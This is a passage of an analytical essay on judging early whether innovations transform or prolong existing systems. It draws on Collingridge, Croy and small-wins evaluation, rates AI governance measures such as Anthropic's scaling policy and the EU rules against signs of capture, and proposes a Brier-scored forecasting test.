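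The sceptical argument covers only the prediction half of this dilemma. The other half, that a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes established, is why it would be a mistake to wait until the label is clear. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and how groups form that have an interest in keeping it. Capture works in much the same way. Once growers have specialised in three crops for a supermarket and their former box customers shop elsewhere, the fuller version will be hard to bring back, even with proof that the supermarket's version changed little.

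Collingridge was mainly concerned with harmful consequences, which people eventually notice. A sustaining innovation may harm nobody and still use up the money and attention that a better one needed. This loss is harder to notice than a visible harm such as smog, so the evidence may appear even later than Collingridge's dilemma suggests.

Collingridge thought that better prediction would not solve the problem. He advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, in which a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply, does little damage, and is easy to correct. He also advised keeping several technical options available. Genus and Stirling explain that a system made of many small units is more flexible than one that relies on a few very large units with specialised infrastructure.

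Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict a technology's effects can't estimate how much corrigibility to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it. He also rejects the advice to keep as many options open as possible, because every decision closes some options and opens others. He argues that people need more *desirable* options, which they can't recognise without some ability to predict. Croy adds that less flexibility can be reasonable when time is short, and gives as examples the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first in a market. The second example is weaker because being first may benefit only the company, and in AI the rush to be first is part of the system that reformers want to replace.

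Corrigibility also needs an adjustment before it can help with H2+ and H2−, because it matters who can make the correction. Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to undo, but an innovation that an incumbent can undo at will is easy to capture. If legislators can tighten a law every year and companies can't opt out of it, its corrigibility helps reformers. A company policy that the board can rewrite is just as corrigible, but the company decides what counts as a mistake.

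### From certainty to odds

Croy's own solution is to argue that people can predict the effects of most technologies to some degree, so they don't face a choice between knowing nothing and knowing too late. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything that would follow from the electric car, but eighty years of experience with cars let people forecast its consequences far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

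Genus and Stirling find in Collingridge the related idea that people may be able to avoid big mistakes by using what is known about similar decisions, even when they know little about the technology itself. If a carmaker offers a city a free traffic app, the city has no data on that app. But it can still ask what happened in other cities after companies gave them free software, how many of those companies later charged for it, and how many cities could still stop using it.

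This answers the strong version of the sceptic's conclusion. Early observable features may change the odds that an innovation will prove transformative, even though they don't settle whether it will. How much they change the odds has to be determined from evidence, and a small change may not be worth acting on.

Croy also says that if nothing is known that distinguishes the alternatives, one may as well choose at random. If a little is known, but too little to justify a single choice, he recommends pursuing varied alternatives, including some that can be corrected. Variety becomes less important as knowledge grows. For someone who funds second-horizon innovations, this means backing several different projects early and concentrating the money later.

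### How groups sort innovations in practice

H3Uni's action-planning guide has one box for sustaining innovations and another for transformative ones. To fill them, teams review the sticky notes in the middle zone of the chart, select those that have a part to play in their future, and add any that are missing. The guide's one hint for finding the transformative innovations is that they will probably come from stories that "particularly energise, excite or inspire you".

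H3Uni admits that identifying H2+ innovations "is not easy" and expects sorting them to be new to most people. It suggests that teams look for encouragement in existing examples of the future they want. It does not ask team members to write down their labels separately before discussing them, record their reasons, or set a date to check whether they were right.

Excitement is a sensible hint for planning, because a team will need energy to carry out whatever it chooses, but it is poor evidence of an innovation's effects. A story may be inspiring only because it is told well, and Pel's Dutch cases suggest that adopters often remove the exciting part of an innovation. The adjustment of one traffic light near The Hague came from a plan with radical potential, but it would have inspired few people.

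Groups may also use the framework without sorting innovations into H2+ and H2−. *Re-orienting research on Sustainable Business Principles, Models and Systems*, by Tafuro, Cerulli and colleagues, reports the results of a March 2024 meeting in Madrid, where fourteen researchers discussed the future of research on sustainable business. The paper repeats the definitions of H2+ and H2−, including the puzzling statement that H2+ innovations also extend H1. It then lists second-horizon innovations, including circular business models, green technology and products for older consumers, without classifying them as H2+ or H2−. Products for older consumers, for instance, could change how society treats ageing or just give existing companies another market.

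The boundaries between the horizons were also inconsistent. The researchers put economies without growth in both the third horizon, as an aspiration, and the second, as a way of getting there. They put frameworks for responsible AI, such as "Ethics by Design", in the third. But a company could adopt such a framework without changing who controls its models, and the framework would then belong in the second horizon and might well be H2−. The workshop was meant to suggest directions for research, so it didn't need a precise classification, but we can't use its list to judge whether people classify innovations reliably.

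Sharpe and colleagues claim, from experience, that discussing an innovation's role can help participants identify which innovations are more likely to lead to transformation. Agreement between people who label the same innovations separately would support this claim, as would a record of innovations that were labelled early and reviewed years later, but their article contains neither.

### Criteria from policy evaluation

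Researchers who evaluate public policy face the same difficulty. Molas-Gallart, Boni and colleagues (2021) ask how to tell whether a particular set of policy experiments is helping to transform a whole system. Evaluators often look for intermediate results they can observe before the system changes.

In *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox*, Termeer and Dewulf (2019) do this for "wicked" problems, which have no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can declare them solved. A small win is a concrete, modest result that still brings about deep change. Evaluators first identify small wins and judge their value. They then check whether the mechanisms that could make the wins grow are working, such as people learning by doing or successful projects attracting money and allies. Finally, they feed the findings back to policymakers. Termeer and Dewulf expect the framework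 to clash with hopes of solving such problems quickly, radically and completely.

The mechanisms are useful early signs of whether an innovation is growing, but they don't show in what direction. Organic food attracted money and allies while supermarkets were reducing it to a farming method. Evaluators therefore also have to judge how deep the change is, and that judgment depends on a view of H3, which people disagree about.

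Two of Termeer's examples, described on a page from Wageningen University, show the difficulty. One is the Vegetarian Butcher, a Dutch company that began by experimenting with meat substitutes and became part of the food company Unilever. The other is De Herenboerderij, a cooperative farm owned by the people who eat its produce, an idea that has spread to more than fifteen other projects. Selling to Unilever may have been the best thing the Vegetarian Butcher could do if H3 is a country that eats less meat, but if H3 is a food system that households control, only the farm is moving towards it.

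Small wins may also fail to transform anything on their own. *Small wins for grand challenges* examined 17 Dutch initiatives for removing plastic pollution. Their growth mechanisms reinforced one another but were generally too weak to transform existing practice, and institutional barriers were the hardest to overcome. *Governing transitions towards a circular economy?* (2018) still gives a reason to look at small steps, because it questions whether change can be deep, large-scale and quick all at once, and whether incremental change has to be slow and superficial. *Small Wins in Practice* applied Termeer and Dewulf's framework to 16 European food initiatives to map their potential for large-scale change. A group has to judge that potential early and can only check its judgment by returning to the initiatives later.

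*Transformative outcomes*, by Ghosh, Kivimaa and colleagues, offers a longer list, with twelve processes that indicate a system may be changing. The team worked with a consortium of innovation agencies for four years. *Practical insights and tools for systemic transitions* explains that the processes fall into three groups: building niches, expanding them, and opening up the established regime. "Shielding", for instance, is part of building niches and means protecting a new idea from dominant market forces while people develop it.

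Supermarket organic food would do well on much of this list because it grew, spread from country to country, and gained legal recognition. It would do badly only on the processes that open up the regime, such as weakening established arrangements or getting incumbents to abandon old assumptions. An evaluator who counted how many of the twelve processes were present could therefore mistake a capture for a transformation. The processes that affect the regime deserve most of the weight in separating H2+ from H2−.

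### Five early signs

The four questions about capture suggest some signs that concern power more directly. Control rights come first, because whoever decides how people may use an innovation will also decide most of its later translations. A power company that leases batteries to households can change the batteries' software overnight, but if the households own the batteries, it has to persuade them first.

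Revocability concerns who can end the arrangement, how quickly and how easily. A legal right usually outlasts a voluntary scheme because repealing it takes a public vote. Revocability can be a misleading sign, though, because legislators may also write a reduced version of an innovation into law, as they did when they defined organic food by farming method alone. An observer should therefore check what has become hard to revoke.

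Dependence on incumbent money is easy to observe but hard to interpret. Pel and colleagues discuss "mission drift", in which commercial pressure pushes an enterprise with social aims back towards business as usual, and mention critics who think this happened to microcredit (small loans to poor people). But the Vegetarian Butcher might have stayed tiny without Unilever's money. Dependence is a stronger warning sign when a single incumbent provides most of the money and can stop at short notice.

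Dropped elements are evidence only if the observer knows what the innovation originally contained. Sharpe and colleagues give the example of "resilience". Ecologists used the word for the ability of natural and human systems to adapt, but planners now often use it for keeping motorways open and aeroplanes flying through floods and storms. These measures help travellers, but they do nothing to change the economy that makes such floods and storms more likely.

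Something similar may be happening to Collingridge's ideas. Genus and Stirling report that the literature on "responsible innovation" often cites his dilemma but rarely examines his arguments in depth. He wanted to shift influence over technology away from incumbents. Genus and Stirling worry that officials will instead use responsible innovation to decide how to carry out an incumbent's plans, and give less attention to which plans to choose.

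Conduct under pressure is probably the most informative sign. A promise is easy to keep until keeping it means losing money or falling behind a rival, so keeping it then is stronger evidence than any document. This sign is also the last to appear, but observers can look for earlier evidence in small tests, such as whether a company publishes an embarrassing result or accepts a short delay, and in how the same organisation treated past promises.

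Innovators who notice the signs can act on them. Pel and colleagues remark that hackerspaces, workshops where people share tools and technical skills, have developed a "sixth sense" for attempts to use them for other purposes, and strategies to resist those attempts. A warning sign may therefore help to prevent the outcome it warns of, which makes the sign look less accurate than it was.

All five signs come from case studies and reasoning about incentives. They are plausible, but case studies tend to describe striking captures, and a sign present in every famous capture may be just as common among innovations that succeeded.

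### The AI cases at the time of adoption

The table applies the signs to eight innovations in AI, taking binding public control as the third horizon. It uses only facts that an informed observer could have known when each innovation was adopted or, for a law, when it was signed or took effect. It leaves out conduct under pressure because nobody could have observed it by then. "Lower" and "higher" compare an innovation's odds of opening the way to public control with those of a typical innovation in the field.

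| Innovation | Who decides how it is used | Who can withdraw it | Who pays | Missing constraint on companies | Early odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 | Nonprofit board | Nonprofit board, under state charity law | Investors | Public veto over releases | Lower |
| Human feedback in commercial models, 2022 | Company | Company | Company | Outside say in training or release | Lower |
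| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic's board | Anthropic | Outside enforcement of the promise to pause | Lower |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Duty to follow the result | Lower |
| British AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Government tests, companies release | Government, or any company that refuses access | Taxpayers | Power to block a release | Mixed |
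| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2025 | Companies, subject to the Commission from August 2026 | EU legislators | Companies and public budgets | Limits on risk fixed in law | Higher |
| Apertus, 2025 | Universities, and anyone with a copy | Nobody, once people have copies | Taxpayers | Power over other developers' models | Mixed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Companies write frameworks, the state enforces them | State legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Companies and the state | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Mixed |

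These ratings are judgments, and a different H3 would change several of them. If the desired future is company-led AI with strong safety practices, Anthropic's policy would be rated "higher", because in 2023 it contained a public promise to pause.

Later events don't all support the ratings. In 2026 Anthropic's board removed the promise to pause, as might be expected when a company can rewrite its own policy. But several governments had by then made such policies compulsory, so the 2023 document may have done more for public control than its "lower" rating implies. OpenAI's structure is a clearer example of how early ratings can mislead. In 2019 it looked like a private arrangement between a charity and its investors, and few observers would have counted charity law as a route to public control. Six years later, two attorneys general used that law to obtain conditions on safety.

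Hindsight also affects the table, even with careful dating. Anyone who fills it in today knows which promises failed, so it seems natural to give "who can withdraw it" its own column. An observer in 2023 might have given more weight to the promise itself, or to the reputation of the people who made it, and rated the same facts differently. The table illustrates how to use the signs but can't show that they work, because the person choosing them had already seen the results.

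### How often a good checklist is wrong

Suppose, however, that the signs do work. Let 10% of innovations be transformative, and let a checklist based on the signs classify 80% of the transformative innovations and 80% of the others correctly. Both figures are invented. Out of 1,000 innovations:

| | Checklist calls it transformative | Checklist does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
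| Other | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The checklist calls 260 innovations transformative, but only 80 of them are, which is about 31%. Although it is right 80% of the time, more than two-thirds of its positive verdicts are wrong. The reason is that there are nine times as many other innovations, so even a small share of mistakes among them outnumbers the correct finds. In general, if *b* is the share of innovations that are transformative and *s* is the checklist's accuracy for each kind, the share of positive verdicts that are correct is

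*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)).

If 30% of innovations are transformative, the answer rises to 63%. NPC's statement that most innovations only prolong existing systems suggests the true share is low, but it can't be estimated without counts.

A checklist like this would still be useful. An innovation that passes it is three times as likely to be transformative as one picked at random. Someone who funds five that pass has an 84% chance of backing at least one transformative innovation, compared with 41% for five random picks, if their outcomes are independent. This supports Croy's advice to back a varied set. The negative results are more reliable, since only 20 of the 740 innovations that fail the checklist, or about 3%, are transformative. But those 20 are a fifth of all the transformative innovations, and a funder who relied only on the checklist would miss them.

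Adding more signs helps less than it seems to, because the signs tend to occur together. A second checklist with the same accuracy would raise the 31% to 64% if its mistakes were independent of the first's. But a company that pays for a project usually also controls it and can cancel it, so three warning signs may provide little more information than one.

The accuracy needed depends on the decision. Abandoning a project because of a 31% or a 3% chance is a serious step. A condition on a grant, such as a right for households to keep their batteries if the company withdraws, is easy to add at the start and worthwhile even when the chance is much lower. Early signs are therefore most useful during negotiations, for choosing which protections to ask for.

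### A proper test

To test whether people can classify innovations early, researchers would have to collect forecasts before the results are known. They could avoid a bias towards famous cases by including every innovation of a given type that an incumbent or government adopted within, say, a two-year period. For each one, they would write a short description of the facts available at adoption, including who controls it, who can withdraw it, who pays and what earlier versions contained.

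The researchers would also write down fixed definitions of H1 and H3, so that two raters can't disagree merely because they want different futures. People can check whether "a public body can legally stop the training or release of any frontier model, and has staff able to judge when it should", but "AI under public control" is too vague to check.

Several raters would then read each description and, without conferring, estimate the probability that the innovation will prolong H1 and the probability that it will help open the way to H3. Half of the raters, chosen at random, would use the checklist of signs, and the rest would rely on their own judgment, to test whether the checklist helps.

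Most innovations probably aren't transformative, so raters could often agree by chance. Two people who each label 10% of innovations transformative at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore usually report how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess. If two raters who each use the label 10% of the time agree on 90% of innovations, that share is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. High agreement would show that raters apply the labels consistently, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

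A review date turns the labels into forecasts that can be proved wrong. For AI, five years might be long enough for a new law or a change of government to test an innovation, and short enough for the answer to be useful. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the innovation, the researchers would have to choose outcomes that leave a record. They could ask whether the element that constrained incumbents is still in force, whether an adopter kept to it when that meant giving something up, and whether another public body has copied or strengthened it. People who haven't seen the forecasts should judge these outcomes. Where some cities or states adopt an innovation and similar ones don't, comparing them would come closer to measuring the opening effect itself.

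The last ingredient is a scoring rule. The Brier score is a common one. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability, square the difference, and take the average over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. With the invented figures above, three ways of forecasting would score as follows:

| Method | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Treat the checklist's verdict as certain | 0.200 |
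| Say 10% for every innovation | 0.090 |
| Say 31% when the checklist is positive and 3% when it is negative | 0.075 |

The checklist improves forecasts when users convert its answers into modest probabilities, but treating it as a verdict produces worse forecasts than ignoring it and quoting the average. A workshop that sorts every sticky note into one of two boxes uses the worst-scoring method, and could improve on it by asking participants to write a percentage on each note.

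The test would need a large sample. If only 10% of innovations are transformative, a sample of 100 contains about ten, and an accuracy of 80% measured on ten cases has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 600 innovations, the margin falls to about ten points. There may not be 600 comparable AI innovations for some time, so researchers would probably have to include innovations from energy, food and transport, then check whether the signs work equally well in each field.

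They could start with past innovations instead of waiting five years. Raters would read descriptions of old innovations with the names and places disguised, based only on documents written before the outcome was known. A rater who recognised the case would have to drop out. Something as well known as organic food would be hard to disguise. The hundreds of local schemes that nobody outside the town remembers would be easier, and the existing literature is also most likely to have missed them.
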